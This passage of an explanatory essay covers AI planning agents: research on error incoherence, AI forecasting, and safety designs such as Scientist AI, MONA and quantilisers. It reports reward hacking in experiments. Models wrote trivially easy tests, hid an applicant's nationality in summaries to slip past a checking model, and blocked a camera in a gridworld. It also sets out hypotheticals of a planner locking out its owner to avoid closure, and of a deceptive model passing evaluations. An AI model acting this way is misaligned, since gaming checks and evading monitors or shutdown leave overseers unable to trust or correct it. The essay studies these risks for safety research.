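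In every setting, variance accounted for a larger share of error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. Answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as those with less, but variance accounted for a substantially larger share of their error. By contrast, allowing models to reason for longer slightly reduced variance's share of error for every model except Sonnet 4.

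Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower share on easy questions and a higher share on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

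Averaging several answers makes a model more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each contributed half of the original error, averaging 32 answers would reduce variance's share of the remaining error to about 3%. But an agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its attempts and replace them with their average.

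Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly specified training objectives, because they expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, that error will dominate as models become more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating might be an example.

### Does inconsistency make an agent safer?

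A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, accepts that error-incoherence rises with the length of a task but rejects most of the paper's inferences from this. Its main objection is to the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests a system that cannot pursue a goal. By the paper's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" although it hardly ever goes wrong, while a rock would be perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. Similarly, a strong chess program plays every game to win, but its few losses may follow no pattern, in which case nearly all its error comes from variance.

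The post also makes these objections:

- **Inability counts as bias.** A small network that cannot follow the optimiser makes consistent errors, but it has no wrong goal. A comparison with larger networks therefore says little about whether more capable systems will have wrong goals.
- **The results on size are mixed.** In most of the experiments, larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. With Google's Gemma 3 models, the share from variance fell with size on four of five groups of questions.
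- **Training isn't random.** The paper argues that almost no system of the general type to which language models belong acts as an optimiser. The same is true of writing grammatical English, and training produces systems that do that.
- **A deceptive model could pass.** A model that hides its goal would behave well while researchers measure it, and the errors that remained could be random.

One of the paper's authors conceded part of this in the comments, agreeing that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. They had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether its errors within a single run fit together. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and promised revisions. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence",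 and the summary by Hägele and colleagues now describes the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent". The paper still concludes that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal.

Another commenter defended the study. If an AI system becomes very good at reaching goals before training has given it the right one, it should pursue the wrong goal competently in a new situation, and so fail in much the same way each time. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that AI systems don't develop in this way. But even this commenter thought it fair to summarize the study as "extremely weak evidence" about whether far more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

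That seems about right for the evidence on goals. The study is better evidence on whether the agents of 2025 could carry out long plans. If runs of the same agent take quite different courses, it is hard to attribute a long-term plan to the model behind them. METR found something similar with GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. But time horizons have grown several times over since, so newer agents must at least be better at recovering from mistakes.

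### Three views of what comes next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that AI models pursue goals in the way the classic argument assumes. In a 2026 essay, he criticised the assumption that they must pursue a single, narrow goal "in a clean, consequentialist manner". He wrote that Anthropic's research, including its work on the personas models adopt, shows that models are far more psychologically complex than that. He also thinks that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat stories about AI behaviour turn out wrong.

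One way to defend this view is to distinguish two programming agents. The first chooses the actions that maximise the probability that the software gets written, so it may find that taking control of more computers would help. The second writes good code because it was trained to. It may understand the argument for taking control but not act on it, because it doesn't choose its actions by maximising that probability. People resemble both agents, since they reached the moon by planning, but an experienced programmer often sees the right fix without comparing alternatives.

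Amodei doubts that power-seeking is inevitable but still considers it a real risk. The Indian Express reports that he publicly called for AI companies to slow down after several hacking incidents in 2026.

His critics expect commercial training to push models towards consistent planning, whatever they are like now. Companies spend heavily on training agents to solve hard problems over long periods. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that solving a new problem means combining many known steps without losing track of the aim. The industry is training models to do this. Another commenter borrows Amodei's phrase for powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and remarks that the geniuses would need to pursue complex, long-term goals coherently to get anything useful done. Even if one company built a capable agent that didn't plan this way, a rival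 might build a stronger one that did.

The growth in time horizons supports the claim that companies are training agents to persist with a task, but it is weaker evidence that the agents' tasks will come to serve one overall goal. A third commenter observes that Google is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, but less coordinated. A person who takes up a hobby unrelated to their work may also become more capable but less coordinated. This commenter still considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, because a system can combine many actions within each of its projects even if the projects don't form a single plan.

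Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects the dangerous type of planning agent to come from a different design than today's language models. He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating human writing, so they pick up human habits along with human skills. He expects a later design to learn a world model from its own experience, keep learning as it runs, and plan to get more of what its reward system favours, as he thinks the human brain does. Such a system would be more like MuZero than Claude. He also thinks it could go from unimpressive to superhuman with little further research, leaving people little time to prepare.

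If Byrnes is right, we can learn little from METR's time horizons or the Hot Mess study about the systems that matter most. Evidence that language models are inconsistent would not be reassuring, because the later design could lack that weakness. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are somewhat at odds with his view, since a language-model agent worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and used them to plan. But what the agent learns about a game stays in the text it can see or save. Its weights do not change as it plays, whereas Byrnes has in mind a system that keeps learning from everything it does.

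## Can planning in the real world be superhuman?

Programs already plan better than any person in chess and Go, but people disagree about whether an AI system could gain a similar lead in politics, business or war. Most sceptics accept that AI will surpass people at many skills, but they doubt that those skills help much when the future is hard for anyone to predict.

### What makes games easy to plan in

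A chess program has a perfect model of the game. Most positions allow only a few dozen moves, the rules determine who has won, and the program can easily play millions of practice games. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman add that a game can be reset, so a program can try a move, see what follows, then return to the same position and try another. A company that raises its prices, by contrast, cannot go back and see what would have happened if it had lowered them.

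Long tasks are also harder to learn by trial and error. Suppose a learner receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. The learner will finish a 10-step task about 60% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 0.6% of the time, so it will rarely find out what works. Barak and Edelman consider this a fundamental obstacle to reinforcement learning in open-ended settings. They wrote before developers routinely used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents, which start with a lot of human knowledge and so probably reach fewer dead ends.

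The real world also limits how fast a system can practise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improved through a cycle of practice and better performance. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while the cars took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely let a car that drove badly practise on busy roads.

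### The case for diminishing returns

Barak and Edelman argue that better information processing helps less the further ahead one plans. In the short term, a sophisticated forecaster easily beats a simple rule of thumb, but uncertainty grows with time until even the best forecaster does no better than the rule. They expect this to happen in politics and business, where outcomes depend on many people who are hard to predict. An AI engineer would therefore have a large advantage over a human engineer, but an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

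Barak and Edelman support this with scores from the Swedish army's entrance exams. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Future doctors had scored 1.2 above, but the chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. If processing information were the key to leading a company, Barak and Edelman would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

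Comparisons between chief executives are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range. Companies choose leaders partly for their contacts, experience and ability to win trust. No chief executive has ever been able to read every document in the company, so these comparisons can't show how much that ability would be worth.

The more important part of Barak and Edelman's argument is that an AI pursuing its own long-term goals would have to beat people assisted by AI, not just unaided people. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other led by a person with AI engineers and advisers. The human-led company can use AI for any work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. They doubt that skill at long-term strategy would give the AI a decisive advantage over such a company.

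They also doubt that a board would trust a strategy that nobody could explain. A chess program may make a queen sacrifice that only an enormous tree of moves can justify, and a company would have to follow a similarly unexplained plan for years before it saw results. One commenter replies that an AI needs to find only one such strategy that works. Another objects to classing science and engineering as short-term work, because mathematicians may pursue a programme for decades before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

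Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on what they call "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that no amount of skill can predict. They believe people are already close to this limit in many important areas, and that there are few real-world tasks in which AI could surpass people as far as it has in chess. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments described earlier do not settle the second prediction, because giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little.

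They also argue that much valuable knowledge comes only from experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials and new economic policies. These experiments take time, and societies limit how many they allow. A planner that thinks a thousand times faster than a person must still wait for the results. A companion guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

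### How far ahead can a planner see?

In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. Suppose the workshop planner's estimate of monthly demand is off by one unit, and the error in its forecast doubles with every month it looks ahead. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 100 units. If e is the error at the start, the useful horizon in months is:

T = log₂(100/e)

| Error at the start | Useful horizon |
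|---|---|
| 1 unit | 6.6 months |
| 0.1 units | 10.0 months |
| 0.01 units | 13.3 months |
| 0.001 units | 16.6 months |

Making the first estimate a thousand times as accurate therefore lets the planner predict only ten months further ahead. Each tenfold improvement adds the same 3.3 months. Weather behaves somewhat like this, and forecasts more than about 15 days ahead are no better than chance.

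Frequent replanning partly overcomes this limit. If the planner measures demand again every month, its error returns to one unit each time and never exceeds two before the next measurement. If it measures every day, the error grows by only about 2% between measurements. The planner still can't forecast demand more than 6.6 months ahead, but it can pursue a goal ten years away by correcting its plan after each measurement.

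Irreversible commitments remain a problem, as with the worn-out machine. If a new factory takes two years to pay for itself, the planner has to decide whether to build it without being able to predict demand over the full two years. Even the most accurate planner in the table can forecast only 16.6 months ahead.

A planner can also change the future so that it has less to predict. The workshop could sign a contract with a customer to sell 50 units a month for two years. It would then know much of its demand without having forecast the market. A planner that keeps cash in reserve can also cope with many futures without knowing which one will occur. Such plans are simple compared with the elaborate strategies that Barak and Edelman criticise. However, people know about contracts and savings too, so a superhuman planner would need some further advantage to do better.

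### A planner only has to beat its rivals

Irreducible uncertainty affects everyone, so a planner can succeed with poor predictions if its rivals' predictions are worse. Small advantages also add up. If a planner has a 55% chance of winning each contest with human rivals, and the stakes are always the same, it has about an 84% chance of winning a majority of 101 contests and more than a 99.9% chance of winning a majority of 1,001.

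An AI can enter that many contests because it can be copied. A human negotiator can handle only a few deals at a time, but a company can run thousands of copies of an AI negotiator. But the calculation assumes that the results are independent. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and a rival who discovers it could exploit every copy.

Speed and breadth matter even when a task doesn't require fast reactions. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. To answer questions in one competition, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He used to think a human sense of how things tend to go mattered more, but he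 now believes people often rely on judgement because they don't have time for a full analysis.

This directly challenges Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas. Each view could be right about different tasks. Reading ten thousand documents may greatly improve an election forecast, but it won't make a drug trial finish sooner.

### Forecasting tournaments

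Forecasting tournaments test one part of a planner's world model, the ability to assign probabilities to future events. They also test whether more skilled forecasters can predict further ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Skill therefore seems to help more in predicting political events on this timescale than in predicting the weather.

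Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI systems. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems in four quarterly tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of the platform's analyses, reports that the professionals won all four, though one win could have been due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI models would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

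In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, meaning the data can't rule out that they are equally accurate. ForecastBench, the institute's test, takes some questions from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it cautions that its way of comparing them with newer systems becomes less reliable over time.

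Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the comparison. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The superforecasters in the 2024 data worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teams do better than individuals. AI systems may also owe some of their accuracy to prediction markets. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the market prices for a set of questions, the model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994.

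*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had received. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had reliably beaten those prices. The superforecasters and the leading AI system came closest. Copying a price is a sensible way to win a tournament, but a planner often has no price to copy. For example, no market predicts what will happen if a particular company changes its supplier.

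On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI took the top two places. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

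The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months. The scoring also rewarded forecasts that stayed close to the truth the longest, which probably helps a system that can update its answers constantly. Constant updating is also useful for a planner, but it is different from predicting further ahead. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

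*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. For forecasting, "soon" is more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform the best human forecasters, especially those working in teams, and the 2026 results suggest only that AI has roughly caught up with the best people. It is still unknown whether people are near the limit of what can be predicted, as Narayanan and Kapoor claim.

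In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander discusses that limit. He considers a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for box-office takings. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, takes this as a sign that there is little room for improvement. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their teams evenly matched, which makes results unusually hard to predict. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters improve on simple guesses about three times as much as the sports markets improved on simple models. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%.

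### From forecasting to choosing

A planner needs to know what will happen if it takes a certain action, and most forecasting tournament questions don't test this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) distinguishes two easily confused abilities. Conditional forecasting is estimating the probability of one event if another occurs, while causal forecasting is estimating what difference the other event makes.

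For example, shops that cut their prices may tend to have falling sales, because owners cut prices when business is bad. A good conditional forecaster would expect poor sales at a shop that has just cut its prices. A planner that treated the poor sales as an effect of the price cut would never cut prices, even when doing so would help.

In tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement, and that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters. To study causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. A real economy can't be reset like this, so good results in Freeciv would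 not guarantee good causal forecasts about one.

Forecasts over many years are even less well tested. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an edge over AI at these, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to check.

### Running a business and negotiating

Running a business requires a system to act on its predictions. In Vending-Bench, a test released by the company Andon Labs in early 2025, language models started with $500 and ran a simulated vending-machine business, which meant ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it. But in its worst run it ended with less than $500, and every model failed in some runs, for example because it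 misread a delivery schedule.

Real customers were harder to handle when Anthropic let a newer Claude model run a small shop in its office later in 2025. The model lost money, partly because customers talked it into giving discounts. Both tests used models that are now well out of date, so they are poor evidence of what agents in late 2026 could do. But they do show that an average result can hide failures that would bankrupt a real company.

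Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, comes closer to politics. Seven players negotiate in private, make alliances and often break them. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. One part of Cicero predicted the other players' moves and planned Cicero's, and a language model wrote messages that fit the plan. Cicero shows that planning can work when success depends on persuading people. But Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear score, and its players can't change what the contest is about, call in a lawyer or refuse to play.

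### "Strategically superhuman" agents

A planner could be far better than people at mathematics without being able to outmanoeuvre a government, and it could outmanoeuvre a government while being hopeless at many other things. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post, therefore proposes a threshold for loss of control that doesn't depend on general intelligence. An agent is "strategically superhuman" if it is better than the best groups of people at strategic action in the real world. The post lists at least three abilities this requires at present:

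- predicting the world accurately in some broad domain, and especially predicting people and groups;
- social skills, including persuasion, delegation and building coalitions;
- planning and gathering resources over years, and adjusting the plans as circumstances change.

A superhuman planning agent could lack many human abilities. The post gives the example of an AI that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube but can pay or persuade someone to do it. The author doesn't expect AI agents to pose existential risks before they reach human level at strategy, but thinks they probably will soon afterwards. Humanity would then be safe only if the agents' goals were compatible with human interests or people could reliably limit what the agents could do.

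A commenter objects that a skilled agent on a laptop, with little money, wouldn't defeat anyone. The author replies that the definition already covers this, because it concerns action rather than reasoning. An agent that can't affect the world has no strategic power, however good its plans are. The workshop planner, for example, can't carry out its best plan if it can't pay for a second machine.

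Starting resources matter a lot. If an AI agent starts with $1 million and increases its wealth by 50% a year, it will need about 30 years to catch up with a rival company that starts with $10 billion and grows by 10% a year. The agent could catch up sooner by stealing money or persuading wealthy people to back it, which is one reason the list includes social skills.

High returns on small sums may not last as the sums grow. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck may have contributed. The forecasting company FutureSearch increased a $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi by 6% between June and September. A trader with billions of dollars could not repeat the developer's return there, because bets that large would move the prices.

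Another objection is that AI tools may make groups of people better at strategy. An agent would then have to be more capable to surpass them, and it might never do so. The author accepts this possibility but doesn't rely on it, because an AI agent could use most of the same tools.

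## Can the useful work be had without the danger?

People want medicines, software and sound business advice from AI, and they may not need a planning agent to get them. Researchers have proposed systems that have no objective, look only a short way ahead, search less thoroughly or plan with an altered model of the world. Each design gives up some of what makes planners useful, and the evidence for most of these designs comes from theory or small experiments.

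### An AI that only predicts

The most ambitious proposal is to keep the world model and remove the objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system Scientist AI. One component generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it to check actions that AI agents propose or to help build more capable AI.

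The workshop owner, for example, could ask how likely he is to make 150 units in ten days if he buys a second machine. The system would give him a probability and leave the decision to him. Training would not reward it for flattering him, because nothing in that training would depend on what he did with the answer.

Training such a system on human writing is difficult because people write to persuade, sell and please, and a model that imitates them may pick up their aims along with their knowledge. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes labelling most text as something a particular person said. If a manufacturer claims in a brochure that its machine never breaks down, the system learns that the manufacturer said so and treats whether it is true as a separate question. The training data would present a statement as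 fact only if it came from a direct measurement, a computation or a proof.

They also require training that compares the predictor's answers with a fixed set of data and never rewards the predictor for what happens after people read those answers. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a system for bringing about particular states of the world.

Separate code would use tools and carry out actions, with the predictor as a safety check. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how likely a specified harm is with and without that answer. Suppose the probability is 1% without the answer and 2% with it. The odds of harm roughly double, so their natural logarithm rises by about 0.7. The designers set a limit on this rise, and the system withholds any answer that would exceed the limit.

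Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a catastrophe, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards this. If a catastrophe required 20 such mistakes, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of all 20 would be about 1 in 10^26. Mistakes with a common cause would be much more likely to occur together, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions about training.

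The proof covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not honest mistakes or people who misuse accurate answers. It also measures harm by what the system could have predicted from its data, so it doesn't protect against hazards the data don't reveal. The researchers specify what the labelling of text must achieve but don't yet have a complete algorithm for it.

An honest prediction can also change what it predicts. If the system announces that a candidate will win an election, more people may vote for that candidate. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen in a world where the system didn't exist or had no influence. But that answer would leave out how people react to the prediction, which may be what the person asking needs to know.

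The predictor would also be easy to turn into a planner. The owner could write a short program that uses it to evaluate a thousand plans and carries out the one most likely to make 150 units. The program would be a planning agent, with the predictor as its world model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor in an agent. The safety check could block harmful plans, but only if the agent's builder left the check on.

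The check must also be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to Bengio, quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If so, it may cost about as much to build as a leading AI model.

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany for researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November. Until then, the case for Scientist AI is mostly theoretical, and it is unclear whether a predictor trained this way could match the leading models.

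### Many services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes dividing the work among many AI systems, an approach he calls "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, with limited time and resources. Some services develop and test new ones, so the collection can keep improving without any single system improving itself. Together, the services could eventually do any kind of work, though none would need a long-term goal.

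In the workshop, one service might forecast demand, another schedule the machines and a third order parts. The scheduler's model would contain machines and deadlines but not the owner's plan to close the workshop, so it would have no reason to change the locks.

However, someone has to choose the services, pass results between them and notice when the whole plan is failing. If people do this, they slow the work down, which is part of Gwern's argument for agents. If an AI system does it, that system needs a broad model and an objective for the whole job, and may then amount to a planning agent that uses the services as tools.

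Drexler answers that planning can be a service too. Some systems would propose plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose. The weakness, as with any recommender, is that people would have to judge plans they may not fully understand. But competing systems with no shared goal would at least give them more than one account of what a plan would do.

The leading AI systems today are general language models that can do many kinds of work, not the collections of narrow specialists that Drexler described in 2019. Still, a coding agent that receives one task, finishes it and stops somewhat resembles one of his services.

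### Letting people supply the foresight

A planner with a short horizon has no reason to prevent a closure next week, but it also has no reason to buy a machine that will pay for itself next week. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a way around this. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and its developers at Google DeepMind designed it for reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of:

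reward now + expected future rewards

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later:

reward now + approval

Suppose the planner can make 10 units today by working. The owner expects a second machine to add 60 units over the ten days, so he adds 60 to the reward for starting the purchase. Training then favours buying the machine, although buying it produces nothing today.

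The method can work even if the owner doesn't recognise a bad plan. Suppose the planner could copy his keys today and use them next week to lock him out. Copying keys looks harmless, so he neither rewards nor punishes it. Ordinary reinforcement learning could still reinforce it because it leads to extra units next week. Under MONA those units don't count, so copying keys earns less than making 10 units today.

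Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It could therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

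In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that the same income left "very little disposable income". A second model that checked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged any. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

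The third experiment used a grid world in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. The second point offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, so an agent with a long horizon learns to block the camera. The agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box, as intended.

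The overseer's judgement must not depend on what happens afterwards. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decision, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough for people to judge accurately. And MONA doesn't remove goals that a model has picked up elsewhere, for example from imitating people.

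The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn strategies that people can't recognise as good. AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol would have been hard to learn this way, because experts at first took it for a mistake. A company whose rivals use ordinary reinforcement learning may be reluctant to accept this limitation. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for present systems, because they think monitoring is enough for now.

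### Searching less hard

A planner that always chooses the highest-scoring plan will choose a terrible plan if its objective scores that plan highest. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a less extreme alternative called a quantiliser. It starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as those a sensible person might produce, weighted by how likely the person is to produce each one. It ranks these plans by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q is 0.1).

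This limits the harm that it can do. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The quantiliser discards all but the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a would cause, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives:

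Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantiliser's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. The designer doesn't need to know which plans are harmful. The limit also covers kinds of harm nobody has thought of, as long as a plan from the trusted distribution would rarely cause them.

Suppose the workshop's manager might write any of 1,000 equally likely plans. One of them would flood the neighbours' cellar, and it also happens to make the most units:

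| q | Plans it picks from | Chance of the flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates the manager) | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.001 (always picks the top plan) | 1 | 100% |

At q = 0.01, the flood is 100 times as likely as it would be with the manager in charge. That may be acceptable for a flooded cellar, but not for a catastrophe. If the manager has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with each decision, the quantiliser's chance could be as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 independent decisions is 63%, compared with 1% for the manager.

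MIRI's *New paper* (2015) mentions this weakness in repeated situations and notes that quantilisers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad results. Plans with many steps are another problem, because a quantiliser that makes ten separate choices at q = 0.1 could make some sequences of actions 10^10 times as likely as before. Applying the method once, to whole policies, is safer, but there are usually far too many policies to list. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisers to multi-step decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for environments with finitely many states.

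In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilisers on three simple control tasks and games whose objectives differed from what the designer wanted. In Hopper, for example, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the objective rewarded it for leaning forwards. An ordinary reinforcement learner leaned so far that it fell over. Quantilisers that learned from human demonstrations beat reinforcement learning in all three tasks.

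Quantilisers were less successful when compared with plain imitation of the same demonstrations. At q = 0.01 the quantiliser did much better than imitation in Hopper, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where their theoretical guarantee applied. One reason may be that they had only a sample of human play and had to learn to copy the best of it.

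Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if the objective can underestimate a plan's value without limit. Only imitation then has a guarantee. The quantiliser discards plans that the objective ranks low, and if some of those are enormously valuable, it could do far worse than imitation.

A larger problem is that a quantiliser can only pick plans that the trusted distribution might have produced. At q = 0.01 it works roughly like a manager who writes 100 plans and picks one of the best. Reaching a plan that a person would think of once in a billion tries requires a q of about one in a billion, which makes the limit on harm a billion times as loose. Quantilisers are therefore better suited to doing familiar work well than to finding plans far beyond human ability.

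### Planning in an altered world

The workshop planner did not change the locks when its model left out the owner's decision to close. A designer could deliberately create such a gap in a planner's knowledge.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) develops this idea. The agent learns a model of the real world, and its designers specify how to alter that model. The agent then works out which action would be best in the altered world and takes that action in the real one. Holtman uses this method to design an emergency stop button that the agent has no reason to disable. He also designs a terminal that lets people correct the agent's objective and reduces the agent's incentive to manipulate them.

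Altering the planner's model removes its reason to change the locks. In the altered model nobody is going to close the workshop, so the planner wouldn't look for another way to keep it open, as it might if it were only banned from changing the locks.

The planner also fails to prepare for events that designers remove from its model. Suppose the owner has announced that he will close the workshop after three days. With the closure removed from its model, the planner still buys the second machine and makes 20 units, when it could have made 30 without it. The designers would have to find events that the planner can safely ignore, and keep its model close enough to the real world for its plans to work.

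The method is also much easier to apply to a planner with a separate, readable model. Holtman specifies hypothetical future systems mathematically. In a large neural network, designers may not be able to find the part that represents the owner's decision. Even if they could change it, the network might infer from other evidence that he was going to close the workshop.

### Guardrails inside the planner

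Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that an explicit planner could be safer than a language model. He described such a planner in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), and V-JEPA 2's robot arm uses a simple version of it. In LeCun's design, the objective is a cost module, which scores how undesirable each predicted result is. Part of this module is fixed, so training cannot change it.

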